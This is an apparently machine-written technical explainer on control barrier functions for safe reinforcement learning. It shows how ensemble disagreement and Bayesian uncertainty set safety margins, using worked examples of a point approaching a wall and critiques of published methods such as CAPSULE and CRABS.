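# Ensemble Disagreement and Bayesian Neural Networks as Safety Margins in Barrier Conditions

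## Barrier conditions and the error of a learned model

A barrier condition is a test that a controller runs at every step to keep a machine within limits. An engineer defines a function h of the machine's state that is zero or positive exactly on the safe states, and the test allows only actions that do not make h drop too far. The idea comes from control theory, where engineers usually have equations for how the machine moves. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, such equations are often missing, and a neural network trained on recorded motion takes their place. The network is always somewhat wrong, so the test sometimes allows an action it should have blocked. Designers therefore make the condition slightly stricter. The size of this margin often depends on how much several networks trained on the same task disagree, or on how much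 a Bayesian neural network's predictions vary across the weights that are plausible given the data.

### The safe set and the barrier condition

The state x is the list of numbers that describes a system at one instant, such as the position and speed of a cart. At each time step, the controller picks an action u, and the dynamics f give the next state, x' = f(x, u). The barrier function h defines the safe set, which consists of all states with h(x) ≥ 0. For a point moving along a line towards a wall at position 1, the natural barrier function is h(x) = 1 − x, the distance left before the wall.

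For a system that moves in steps, the barrier condition is

h(x') ≥ (1 − α) h(x), with α between 0 and 1.

So α is the largest share of h that the system may use up in one step. If the point is at x = 0.9 and α = 0.2, then h is 0.1, its next value must be at least 0.08, and the point can move no further than 0.92. From there it can move to at most 0.936, then 0.9488, so the largest allowed step shrinks as the point nears the wall. With α = 1 the condition requires only h(x') ≥ 0, and the point could jump straight to the wall.

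Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, extended barrier conditions from continuous to discrete time and applied them to a two-legged robot walking among moving obstacles. The discrete-time form suits reinforcement learning because the controller already works in sampled time (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Some authors write α for what is 1 − α here.

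A system that meets the condition at every step never leaves the safe set, and the proof is a short induction. Suppose the system starts inside, so that h(x₀) ≥ 0. Take any step t at which h(xₜ) ≥ 0. Since 1 − α is not negative, (1 − α)h(xₜ) is not negative either, and the condition gives

h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − α) h(xₜ) ≥ 0.

The next state is therefore also in the safe set. Since the first state was inside, every later state is too. Control theorists call a set with this property forward invariant. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) chains the inequalities to get a slightly stronger result, h(xₜ) ≥ (1 − α)ᵗ h(x₀), which means that h can shrink no faster than a geometric sequence that never reaches zero.

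The proof assumes that the condition holds at every step. This requires every safe state to have at least one available action that meets the condition, and only a function h for which this is true counts as a control barrier function. Distance to the wall does not qualify for a heavy cart, because brakes act on the cart's speed, and a fast cart close to the wall will hit it however hard it brakes. Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, call such a state irrecoverable: it is safe now but leads to an unsafe state whatever the agent does next. The moving point avoids this problem because its action sets its speed directly. A condition on sampled states also guarantees nothing about the motion between two samples (*Zero-order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, 2024).

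### The safety filter

An agent trained for reward has no particular reason to propose actions that meet the condition. Designers therefore put a safety filter between the agent and the machine. It takes the proposed action, u_nom, and solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over the available actions u, subject to h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − α) h(x).

The filter leaves the proposed action unchanged if it already meets the condition, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest action that does. For the point and the wall, where only one direction matters, this reduces to a cap on u.

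If the next value of h is a linear function of the action plus a constant, the problem is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle fast enough to control a robot. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) uses only barrier functions of the form h = pᵀx + q to keep the problem a quadratic program. For general h and f, the discrete-time condition gives a nonlinear program, which is harder to solve, as Agrawal and Sreenath found.

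The filter also has limits unrelated to error in f. *FAITH* (2026) notes that the smallest change to an action may not be the best change for the task, so filtering can turn a good policy into a mediocre one. It is also possible that no available action meets the condition, in which case the nearest-action rule does not identify the least harmful one. Cheng and colleagues therefore add a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the condition at a very large penalty (they suggest a weight of about 10¹²). Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, do the same and state that a step with positive slack has no certificate. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that a working filter needs a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

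### Where the model comes from

The filter needs f to check an action before the machine takes it. Model-based reinforcement learning estimates f from the agent's own experience. The agent acts for a while and records transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. A neural network then learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. The algorithm uses the refitted model to improve the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. The agent then follows the improved policy to collect the next batch of transitions, and the cycle repeats.

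Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, write that learning with a model takes fewer interactions with the real system than learning without one, and that it risks model bias, where a policy performs well on the model but poorly on the real system.

Luo and Ma's algorithm starts from a policy that is safe but gets almost no reward. In each round it collects data while a certified fallback policy keeps it safe, refits the dynamics model, learns a new barrier function, and improves the policy subject to that barrier. On four pendulum and cart-pole tasks it had no safety violations during training, while the four methods they compared it with had many. Even on a plain two-dimensional pendulum, methods that learn safety from observed failures needed at least 80 unsafe trajectories. The problems were deliberately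 small, with two to four state variables. In higher dimensions Luo and Ma found it harder to learn a model that was accurate enough, even on data like its training data.

Each time the policy improves, the agent visits somewhat different states, so the safety filter relies on the model where earlier data may be sparse. Kushwaha and Biron acknowledge this problem in their own method. They measure the model's error on data from random or simple controllers, but the policy that later runs behind the filter visits other states.

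### From a bound on the error to a margin

The learned model predicts the next state x̂', and the actual next state is x'. The model error is x' − x̂'. A filter that uses the model checks h(x̂'), but safety depends on h(x').

Suppose somebody can vouch that the error is never larger than e, so ‖x' − x̂'‖ ≤ e. Suppose also that h has Lipschitz constant L, which means that moving the state by some distance changes h by at most L times that distance. For the wall, h = 1 − x and L = 1. Then the true value of h lies at most L·e below the predicted one:

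h(x') ≥ h(x̂') − L‖x' − x̂'‖ ≥ h(x̂') − L·e.

If the filter now insists on

h(x̂') − L·e ≥ (1 − α) h(x),

the two lines together give h(x') ≥ (1 − α) h(x). The true system meets the original barrier condition, and the induction goes through as before. The quantity L·e is the margin.

The tightened condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it allows for an error of full size that pushes straight towards the boundary, and most errors are smaller and push in other directions. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) notes more generally that a controller designed for the worst case has to act more cautiously than one with the true model. A large margin can also leave the filter with no admissible action.

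Part of the excess is avoidable. Kushwaha and Biron use a barrier function that is linear in their model's variables, so only the component of the error along the barrier's gradient can cause harm. They measure that component on held-out data and set the margin to a high quantile, such as the 95th or 99th percentile. On a cart-pole, their filter had no violations and lost no reward compared with the unfiltered agent. On two simulated running robots, the margins were large, the filter often relied on slack, and the benefit was inconsistent.

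Other papers use the same inequality with more terms in the margin. Xiao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation*, put a filter on a small radio-controlled car whose dynamics networks were trained in simulation and then on a little real data. Their margin has to exceed the networks' prediction error plus the error in a running estimate of conditions such as friction and load. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the barrier condition holds on average for a system with random disturbances if the model meets its own version with a margin of L times the sum of the errors in the predicted mean and the predicted amount of noise.

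These proofs all assume a bound on the error, but training a network does not provide one. The network's average error on recorded transitions is easy to measure, but the filter needs the error at the current state and action, which depends on a true next state that has not yet been observed. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) estimates from samples how fast the error can grow and keeps the system inside a trusted region around the data where the error remains below a chosen ε. Methods that use ensembles or Bayesian neural networks instead guess e at each state and action from the model's own outputs.

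### Models that come with a measure of doubt

A prediction can be uncertain because the system is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because data are missing (epistemic uncertainty). Gusts of wind move a drone differently on two flights that start alike, and more data will describe the gusts better but won't remove them. If nobody has flown the drone near the ceiling, the model has to extrapolate there, and a few flights in that region would resolve the epistemic uncertainty.

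A fixed bound e is most natural for error caused by missing data. If the disturbances are random and unbounded, no finite e covers them all. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, recall that such a system eventually leaves any bounded safe set with probability 1, so they instead bound the probability that it leaves within a given number of steps.

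A neural-network ensemble is a set of several networks trained separately on the same task. Luo and Ma's networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the data, while Kaypak and colleagues also give each network its own random resample of the data. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and may disagree where data are scarce, so designers treat the spread of their mean predictions, called the ensemble disagreement, as a sign of missing data. Each network may also output a variance, called the predicted noise, which represents randomness in the system.

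A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set of weights. Training updates a prior distribution towards weights that explain the data, which gives the posterior. The posterior cannot be computed exactly for networks of useful size, so practitioners sample weights from an approximation and measure how much the predictions vary between samples, called the posterior spread.

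A Gaussian process uses a kernel, a formula for how similar two inputs are, instead of network weights. It computes a mean and a standard deviation for the unknown function at any new input from the recorded data. Cheng and colleagues used one to learn the unknown part of their system's dynamics, partly because, under assumptions about the unknown function, theory justifies an interval of a certain number of standard deviations around the mean. The time needed for exact computation grows with the cube of the number of data points, and they kept only about the latest 1,000.

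### The wall, with five networks

The point and the wall can now serve as a test case. Its dynamics have the same form as those of Cheng and colleagues, a known part plus an unknown one:

x' = x + 0.1u + d(x).

The action u is a speed, the factor 0.1 is the length of a time step, and d(x) is a drift that depends on position, like the drift caused by a sloping floor. There is no randomness. The wall is at 1, h = 1 − x, α = 0.2, and the point is at x = 0.9. Five networks have learned the drift from data, and at x = 0.9 they predict 0.009, 0.010, 0.011, 0.012 and 0.013.

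A designer who ignores the disagreement uses the mean, 0.011. The condition requires x' ≤ 0.92, so

0.9 + 0.1u + 0.011 ≤ 0.92,

and the largest permitted action is u = 0.090. If the agent proposes u = 0.5, the filter hands the machine 0.090.

Suppose the fifth network is right and the true drift is 0.013. The point lands on 0.922, where h is 0.078 instead of the required 0.080. The shortfall is this gap of 0.002 between the h that the condition requires and the h that the true system reaches after the model's prediction has passed the test. One such step does no damage because the wall is still some way off, but shortfalls add up. If the error stays at 0.002 and the agent keeps moving toward the wall as fast as the filter allows, h falls from 0.1 to 0.078, 0.060 and 0.046, and the point passes the wall on the eleventh step.

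Cheng and colleagues proved that if the condition fails by at most ε at every step, the system stays in the slightly larger set where h ≥ −ε/α. Here that bound is −0.002/0.2 = −0.01, so the point approaches 1.01 but does not pass it. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, obtain a bound of the same form, −Lγ/α for a model error of at most γ, when the controller works on a compressed version of the state. A small α, which looks like the cautious setting, delays the violation but makes the eventual overshoot larger. At α = 1 the same agent would cross the wall by 0.002 on the first step and go no further.

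With a margin, the limit on the action becomes u ≤ 0.090 − 10e, since L = 1 and a unit of u moves the point by 0.1. For e = 0.002, the limit is 0.070. An action at this limit moves the point to exactly 0.92 if the drift is 0.013, and to 0.916 if the first network was right and the drift is 0.009.

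## Subtracting a multiple of the ensemble's spread

In the wall example, the margin e was a number that somebody vouched for. With an ensemble, a designer can instead compute e = kσ at every step, where σ is the standard deviation of the networks' predictions for the current state and action, and k is a scaling factor. The filter then becomes stricter where the networks disagree and gives the agent more freedom where they agree. How well kσ substitutes for a real bound depends first on what σ measures and then on k. An ensemble yields two different spreads, and published systems do not all use the same one.

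### Training the networks

The networks in an ensemble start from different random weights and train on the transitions in different mini-batches, which are small random groups. Bootstrapping, the resampling that Kaypak and colleagues use, can make the networks differ more. The engineer builds each network its own dataset, as large as the original, by drawing from the recorded transitions at random with replacement, so some transitions appear several times and others not at all. The chance that a particular one of N transitions is never drawn is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, about 37% for large N, so each network trains on average on about 63% of the distinct transitions.

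Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, bootstrapped their ensembles and found five networks sufficient for every task they tried. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, also recommend five, but they trained every network on the full dataset. Random starting weights and shuffling produced enough variety, and bootstrapping made their results worse. They explain that training can settle on many different sets of weights, so the starting point alone makes the networks differ, while bootstrapping weakens each network by training it on only 63% of the data. *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2019) takes the same approach for robot hands.

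Lakshminarayanan and colleagues judged their ensembles by how well they predicted test data, which is not quite what matters for a margin. If the record contains only one transition from some corner of the state space, five networks trained on the full data will all fit it and may well agree there. With bootstrapping, the chance that all five training samples include that transition is 0.63⁵, or about 10%, so at least one network will usually have to extrapolate. The resulting disagreement is a fair sign that the prediction depends on one observation. A bootstrapped ensemble could therefore predict slightly worse and still give a more useful spread.

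Both groups also let each network output two things, a mean μ and a variance s², the predicted noise. For a true next value y, training minimises

(y − μ)² / (2s²) + ½ log s².

The first term penalises prediction error, but less when s² is large, and the second penalises a large s². If many transitions share roughly the same input, the s² that minimises their total loss is the average of (y − μ)² over them. The predicted noise is therefore the network's typical squared error on its training data, whatever causes that error. The formula does not determine s² where there are no training data. Chua and colleagues warn that the variance takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike the training data and that this can disrupt planning.

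### Two variances in one prediction

To combine the networks, imagine picking one of the M networks at random and then drawing the next state from the Gaussian that it predicts. The mean of such draws is the average μ̄ of the networks' means, and their variance is

total variance = average of s₁², …, s_M² + average of (μ₁ − μ̄)², …, (μ_M − μ̄)².

The first part is the average predicted noise, and the second is the square of the ensemble disagreement. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues give the same formula, arranged differently.

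One part can be large where the other is small. Suppose gusts of wind blow on the line that leads to the wall, but only around position 0.5, where the agent has recorded thousands of steps. The five networks predict drifts of 0.0109, 0.0110, 0.0110, 0.0110 and 0.0111 there, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.004. At position 0.9, the air is still and there are few data. The networks predict drifts of 0.009, 0.010, 0.011, 0.012 and 0.013, as before, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.0005.

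| Position | Average predicted noise | Disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (gusts, much data) | 0.0040 | 0.00006 | 0.0040 |
| 0.9 (still air, few data) | 0.0005 | 0.0014 | 0.0015 |

The columns are standard deviations, so their squares add. A margin based on predicted noise is eight times wider at 0.5 than at 0.9, while one based on disagreement is more than twenty times wider at 0.9 than at 0.5. The noise column is nearly useless against errors from missing data, and the disagreement column is just as bad against gusts. At k = 2, the noise column gives a margin of 0.001 next to the wall, where the error is 0.002 if the fifth network is right.

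A network that outputs only a mean doesn't estimate the noise in its data. The spread of several such networks is often used to estimate uncertainty, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this on 20 points from a noisy cubic curve. The spread did worse than a single network with a learned variance, and an ensemble of networks with learned variances did better still, especially far from the data. In a system without noise, however, such as the original wall example, a margin needs only the disagreement between networks.

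### The margin at the wall

The five predictions at x = 0.9 have a standard deviation of 0.0014 (dividing by 5). With e = kσ, the limit on the action becomes

u ≤ 0.090 − 10kσ.

The filter permits u = 0.062 with k = 2 and u = 0.048 with k = 3. If the true drift is 0.013, the point lands at 0.9192 or 0.9178 respectively, both within the limit of 0.92. With k = 1 it would land at 0.9206, exceeding the limit by 0.0006, even though one of the five networks had predicted the drift exactly.

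A margin of 2σ covers the predictions of all five networks. No number in a set of M lies more than √(M − 1) standard deviations (dividing by M) from the set's mean, and for five numbers this limit is 2. A larger k therefore matters only if the true value lies outside the range of the five predictions. If the drift is really 0.016, even k = 3 leaves a shortfall of 0.0008.

A margin also keeps the system away from the boundary, by a distance larger than the margin itself. The tightened condition lets the predicted h fall by at most αh − kσ. Once h is below kσ/α, this allowance is negative and the filter requires the point to retreat. With α = 0.2 and a constant σ, the buffer is 0.014 at k = 2 and 0.021 at k = 3. The buffer is relative to the mean prediction, so a persistent error in that prediction can reduce it. With a true drift of 0.013 and k = 2, an agent that always pushes towards the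 wall as hard as the filter permits comes to rest 0.004 short of it. Without a margin, the same agent ended up behind the wall.

### Barrier functions of several variables

Most systems have more than one state variable, and the networks' predictions then have a covariance matrix Σ, with the variance of each variable on the diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. The margin has to turn Σ into one number, the plausible drop in h. If h is smooth and the error ε is small,

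h(x̂' + ε) ≈ h(x̂') + ∇hᵀε,

where ∇h is the gradient of h at the predicted state. The variance of ∇hᵀε is ∇hᵀΣ∇h, so the condition becomes

h(x̂') − k√(∇hᵀΣ∇h) ≥ (1 − α) h(x).

For the wall, ∇h = −1 and the square root is σ again.

Cheng and colleagues use a slightly different form in their safety filter. For their linear barrier functions h = pᵀx + q, the margin is k times the sum of |pᵢ|σᵢ over the state variables, as if the errors in all the variables were in their harmful directions at once. The absolute values make each variable's uncertainty lower h, whatever the sign of pᵢ. A third form, kL√(tr Σ), needs only a Lipschitz constant L of h and the trace of Σ, which is the sum of the variances. It is never smaller than the form with the gradient, because it treats the whole error as pointing straight at the boundary.

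The size of the difference depends on the units. Take a heavy cart whose barrier function depends on both position and speed, h = 1 − x − 0.1v, and suppose the networks' spread is 0.001 in position and 0.01 in speed, with no correlation between the two. At k = 1, the gradient form gives a margin of 0.0014, Cheng and colleagues' sum gives 0.0020, and the Lipschitz form gives 0.0101. The Lipschitz margin is seven times the gradient margin because the trace counts the large spread in speed at full weight, although speed affects h only a tenth as much per unit as position does.

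The gradient form ignores the curvature of h. If the safe set is a disc, with h = 1 − x² − y², and the predicted state is (0.9, 0), an error of 0.05 in y does not change h to first order but lowers its true value by 0.0025. The gradient form also relies on the covariances, which five networks estimate poorly. The covariance matrix of five predictions has rank at most four, so for a robot with twelve state variables there are at least eight directions in which the networks show no disagreement. If the barrier gradient is close to one of these directions, the margin is almost zero. Designers can avoid this problem by keeping only the diagonal of Σ, but that ignores real correlations.

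Kaypak and colleagues use the Lipschitz form without k and with a different Σ, the covariance of the noise that one network predicts. Their condition concerns the average of h over a random next state. When h is curved, this average can be lower than h at the average next state, but by at most L√(tr Σ). Subtracting that term therefore covers only randomness in the next state. Disagreement affects their method because the planner draws a network at random for each step of each simulated trajectory and tests the condition on that network.

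In their experiments with three simulated vehicles, L was 1 and α was 0.05. If the networks correctly learn the noise they added to the simplest vehicle, the margin is about 0.0013, for an h that ranges from −1 to 1. Dividing by α gives a buffer of 0.026. They ran 200 evaluation episodes for each of five trained policies on each of six tasks, and every episode was safe. A baseline that used the same type of ensemble, but a learned classifier of unsafe states instead of the barrier, was also safe in every episode on five of the tasks and in 89.5% of episodes on the sixth. Most of the safety on these tasks evidently did not depend on the margin.

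### When the effect of the action is uncertain too

So far the networks have disagreed only about the drift, and the margin has been the same for every action. In practice they also disagree about what an action does, for instance because the motor is stronger or weaker than expected. Write the wall's dynamics as

x' = x + (0.1 + b)u + d(x),

where b is an unknown correction to the strength of the motor. Let the networks' predictions of b average zero with a standard deviation of 0.005. The filter at x = 0.9 then requires

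0.9 + 0.1u + 0.011 + k(0.0014 + 0.005|u|) ≤ 0.92.

At k = 2 the largest permitted action falls from 0.062 to 0.056. The margin now grows with the size of the action, so the constraint is tighter for larger actions, whatever the distance to the wall.

Adding the two spreads assumes the worst case for both at once. A designer can instead compute each network's complete prediction for the action u and take the standard deviation across the networks. If the errors in d and b are uncorrelated, this standard deviation is √(0.0014² + 0.005²u²), and the limit is about 0.061. The square root turns the quadratic program into a second-order cone program, which takes more computation but can still be solved with standard solvers.

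If the networks disagree strongly about the motor, pushing may stop helping. With a spread of 0.05 in b and k = 3, one unit of backward push moves the point away from the wall by 0.1 in the mean prediction but adds 0.15 to the margin. Every push therefore makes the worst case worse, and the safest action under this condition is to do nothing.

### What five networks can support

The usual scaling factors, 2 and 3, come from the normal distribution, in which 95% of draws lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean and 99.7% within 3. Those percentages assume that the mean and standard deviation are known exactly. An ensemble of five networks gives only rough estimates of both, and the error in those estimates alone means that a larger factor is needed for the same coverage.

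To see by how much, make the most favourable assumption available. The five predictions are independent draws from one normal distribution, and the true drift is a sixth draw from the same distribution. Let s be the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squares by 4 and is 0.00158 here. The gap between the sixth draw and the mean of the other five has a variance of 1 + 1/5 times the true variance, where the extra fifth comes from the uncertainty in the mean. Since s is itself an estimate, the gap divided by s follows √1.2 times Student's t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal. Its 97.5% point is 2.776, so an interval with 95% two-sided coverage needs

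k = 2.776 × √1.2 ≈ 3.04.

With a factor of 1.96, the coverage is only 85%. The required factor falls as the ensemble grows, to 2.37 for ten networks and 2.14 for twenty.

Computing the standard deviation with a divisor of 5, as in the wall example, makes it about 11% smaller than with a divisor of 4, so the factor for 95% coverage rises to 3.40. Using that factor would lower the permitted action at the wall to 0.042. With a divisor of 5, k = 2 covers 82% and k = 3 covers 93%. By default, NumPy divides by the number of networks and PyTorch by one less, so two teams that both report k = 3 with five networks can have margins that differ by 12%.

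Only one side of the interval matters to a barrier, because a drift weaker than predicted leaves the point further from the wall. The chance of a harmful miss is therefore half the probability outside the two-sided interval, about 9% for k = 2 and 3.5% for k = 3. These rates are high for a test that runs many times a second. They are also optimistic, because they assume that the true drift is like a sixth draw from the distribution that produced the five networks' predictions. That assumption fails if the networks share mistakes, which can happen because they share data and architecture.

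### A pendulum and a small robot

*Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Wang, Borquez and Bansal, 2024) is an early use of this margin in reachability analysis, the branch of control theory that computes the set of states from which some controller can keep the system safe despite any bounded disturbance. The designer specifies a failure set, and the computation produces a value function V, which is the closest the system would come to the failure set if the controller acted as well as possible and the disturbance were as harmful as possible. States with V > 0 are safe. V serves much the same purpose as h, but the computation finds V, so the designer doesn't have to guess a function that works for a heavy cart.

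Wang and colleagues treat the model's error as the disturbance. Five networks each predict the drift and, separately, the effect of the action, and the computation allows each number to be wrong by up to 3 standard deviations of the five predictions. Since the error in the effect of the action grows with the action, the allowance does too. The resulting controller pushes as hard as it can in a direction that raises V even under the worst allowed error, and applies no action if neither direction is certain to help, as in the do-nothing case in the wall example. Wang and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if the real error lies within the allowance at every state. They kept the factor at 3 in all experiments.

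In the first experiment, a simulated pendulum had to stay within 0.6π radians of upright for 0.7 seconds. The networks were trained on 300 samples from random actions. Wang and colleagues computed the true safe set from the pendulum's equations, and the set from their method lay entirely inside it. A baseline that used only the mean of the five networks labeled some unsafe states safe. Another baseline replaced the action-dependent error with its largest value over all actions, and it found a smaller safe set. The same simplification would make the filter too cautious in the wall example. With actions up to 1 in size, k = 2 and the earlier spread of 0.005, the margin would be 0.0128 for every action, and the filter would make the point move backwards.

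Another baseline set the allowance by conformal prediction, which takes a high quantile of the model's errors on held-out data, here 5,000 samples with 95% coverage. The same allowance applied to every state, so the worst regions determined its size, and the safe set was empty. Wang and colleagues count this result in the ensemble's favor, which is partly justified because the ensemble's spread varies from state to state. But the 3σ allowance lacked the statement about coverage that came with the conformal one, and it could be shown to be large enough on the pendulum only because the equations were known.

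The second experiment used a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, carrying a load at constant forward speed inside a rectangular area. The training data were 120 drives of about five seconds each under random steering. From two starting states that the mean-only method had classified as safe, its controller drove the robot out of the area. From two nearby states in the ensemble's safe set, the ensemble's controller kept it inside. Because the starting states differ, this shows that the mean-only set was too large, but not that the margin would have kept the robot inside from the same positions. In a last test, two controllers started from the same state, and the one using the learned model with its margin outperformed one using a textbook car model, which let the robot leave the area. This test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the margin, because the model also changed.

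The number of real drives is small. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the main gap, which is that their bounds might not accurately reflect the actual errors, although their proof assumes that they do. They add that the method does not scale well to systems with many state variables, which is one reason to return to barrier conditions that a filter checks one step at a time.

### CAPSULE

In *CAPSULE*, Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026) apply such a filter to simulated walking and running robots, which have many more state variables than a pendulum. Before the agent starts learning, they train an ensemble on a million recorded transitions. Each network predicts the change in state as a drift plus a term proportional to the action, which keeps the filter easy to solve. It also outputs a noise level σ(x) that depends only on the state, because including the action complicated the learning and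 gave poor estimates from limited samples. In the online phase, the agent proposes an action, a second network adds a correction that imitates the filter's past interventions, and the filter changes the sum as little as possible. A slack variable relaxes the constraint in states where no action satisfies it.

The filter's condition is

h(x + f̄(x) + ḡ(x)u − p σ̄(x)) ≥ (1 − α) h(x),

where f̄ and ḡ are the averages of the networks' drift and action terms, σ̄ is the average of their noise levels, and p is the scaling factor. Narava and colleagues write that the ensemble accounts for missing data and that their formulation captures the total uncertainty. The formula does not bear this out. σ̄ corresponds to the first part of the variance decomposition, and the disagreement between the networks' means, the second part, appears nowhere. If the networks gave wildly different drifts and each reported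 little noise, the margin would be small. For the wall at 0.9, where the noise was 0.0005 and the disagreement 0.0014, p = 2 gives a margin of 0.001, half of the error if the fifth network is right.

In these tasks, the simulated robots follow fixed equations of motion, so the noise level the networks learn mostly reflects their own error in fitting the recorded data. That error is informative where the online agent stays close to those data. But the agent learns to run faster, which takes it to states that the recording may not contain.

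The same formula has a second problem. It subtracts the spread from the predicted state before evaluating h, which lowers h only if h rises with every state variable it depends on. For the wall, h = 1 − x falls as x rises. Subtracting pσ̄ from x moves the test point away from the wall and raises h, so the margin has the wrong sign. With a spread of 0.0014 and p = 2, the filter would permit u = 0.118, compared with 0.090 without a margin. With a drift of 0.013, the shortfall would be 0.0048. Narava and colleagues put absolute value bars around σ̄, which is already positive. Cheng and colleagues, whose work they build on, put the bars around the coefficients of h, so their margin always tightens the condition.

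Whether the error affected the experiments depends on h, which Narava and colleagues do not write out. Their tasks come from *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a public benchmark in which a robot earns more reward the faster it moves and incurs a cost of 1 at every step where its speed exceeds a limit. The benchmark's *Safe Velocity* page sets the limit at half the top speed that a standard learning algorithm reaches without constraints. The natural barrier function for these tasks is the limit minus the current speed, which suggests that Narava and colleagues used it. *V-OCBF* (2025), a method that learns barrier functions from recorded data, uses this function as its measure of safety on the same tasks, with limits of 0.74 for the one-legged Hopper, 2.34 for Walker2D and 3.21 for Half-Cheetah.

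When h falls as speed rises, subtracting the spread loosens the condition. Suppose the networks predict a speed of 3.25 for Half-Cheetah at the next step, which is over the limit, with a spread of 0.05. At p = 2, the formula evaluates h at a speed of 3.15 and gives 0.06, which is inside the safe set. With the correct sign, it would evaluate h at 3.35 and give −0.14. The problem disappears if Narava and colleagues used a barrier function that rises with speed, or wrote their code with the opposite sign, but the formula as published does not protect a speed limit.

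The reported results are still favourable. Narava and colleagues compared CAPSULE on Hopper, Walker2D and Half-Cheetah with three methods that learn to keep the expected total cost within a threshold, which they set to zero. They trained for a million steps with five random seeds. CAPSULE had the fewest violations on all three tasks, and far fewer than the baselines on Walker2D. Every method accumulated many violations on Half-Cheetah, where a run continues after the robot has toppled or exceeded the limit. CAPSULE's rewards were comparable to the baselines', except that one baseline earned more on Hopper and Walker2D by breaking the limit more often.

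CAPSULE did not eliminate violations, and it had an advantage over the baselines because its networks had trained beforehand on a million transitions that the baselines did not get. Narava and colleagues report no run without the margin, so the improvement may come entirely from the filter and the model's mean prediction, and a margin of either sign could have only a minor effect.

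## Requiring every network to satisfy the condition

A margin of kσ leaves the designer with a factor to choose. Some systems avoid the choice by treating the K networks' predictions as the set of possible next states. They allow an action only if the barrier condition holds for every one of them:

h(x̂'ᵢ) ≥ (1 − α) h(x) for i = 1, …, K.

Only the network with the lowest predicted h matters, so a fitting name is the worst-network rule. At the wall, the worst network is the fifth, which predicts a drift of 0.013. The condition becomes

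0.9 + 0.1u + 0.013 ≤ 0.92,

and the largest permitted action is u = 0.070.

The margin relative to the mean prediction is 0.002, or 1.41 standard deviations. The number of standard deviations changes from state to state. If four networks agree and the fifth predicts a much stronger drift towards the wall, the worst prediction is 2 standard deviations from the mean. If the fifth predicts a weaker drift instead, the worst prediction is only 0.5 standard deviations from the mean. With five networks, the rule therefore acts like a scaling factor that varies between 0.5 and 2.

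In return, the filter needs no Lipschitz constant, gradient or covariance matrix. It evaluates h at each predicted state, so it accounts for the curvature of h and cannot make CAPSULE's mistake of shifting the state in the harmless direction. It also handles networks that disagree about the motor, because each network contributes its own constraint on u. For a linear h, these constraints are linear and the filter remains a quadratic program, with K constraints instead of one. But the rule still gives no protection in directions where the five networks happen to agree, and it ignores predicted noise because it uses only their means.

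A single bad network can also make this requirement much stricter. Suppose a sixth network trained poorly and predicts a drift of 0.030. The limit on the action drops from 0.070 to −0.1, so the point has to back away from the wall. A margin of 2σ would lower the limit almost as much, to −0.086.

### One chance in six

The rule works as long as at least one network predicts an h no higher than the true one, however wrong the other four are. How often it fails depends on how the true system relates to the networks. The most favorable assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the true dynamics and the K networks could swap places without changing any probability. Each of the K + 1 models is then equally likely to give the lowest h, so the rule fails with probability 1/(K + 1).

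With K = 5 networks, the worst-network rule has a one in six chance of a harmful miss. Under the stronger assumption of normally distributed predictions, the chance was about 9% for k = 2 and 3.5% for k = 3, so the worst-network rule is less strict than either. Reducing the chance to 1% takes 99 networks, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 999. If the networks share mistakes, the chance of a harmful miss is higher than these figures.

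The rule also doesn't limit how far a point can fall short of the condition. If the true drift is 0.016, an action of 0.070 takes the point to 0.923, which is 0.003 short. With k = 3 the shortfall was 0.0008.

The one-in-six chance that the truth is worse than every network applies to a single state, and an agent visits many. If the five networks and the truth were ranked afresh at random at every step, the truth would rank worst at least once in ten steps with probability 84%. Neighbouring states mostly share a ranking, so the real probability is lower, though still above one in six. Even when the truth is worse than every network, a shortfall occurs only if the action is close to its limit.

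The argument also assumes that the action was chosen without using the predictions. A planner that tries many actions and keeps one that passes is more likely to choose an action for which all five networks overestimate h. Both barrier methods below choose actions this way.

### CRABS

Luo and Ma apply the rule with five networks in their algorithm CRABS (Co-trained Barrier Certificate for Safe RL), which starts from a safe, low-reward policy and improves it round by round. Their safety argument requires a calibrated model, one whose set of predicted next states always contains the true next state. They say that how to obtain such a model is an open question, especially for inputs unlike the training data. They instead use the set of the five networks' predicted means, which they describe as a coarse approximation.

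The barrier function h in CRABS is also a neural network. It must be positive at the starting state and negative at every unsafe state. From any state with h ≥ 0, the policy's action must lead to h ≥ 0 at all five predicted next states, which is the barrier condition with α = 1 under the worst-network rule.

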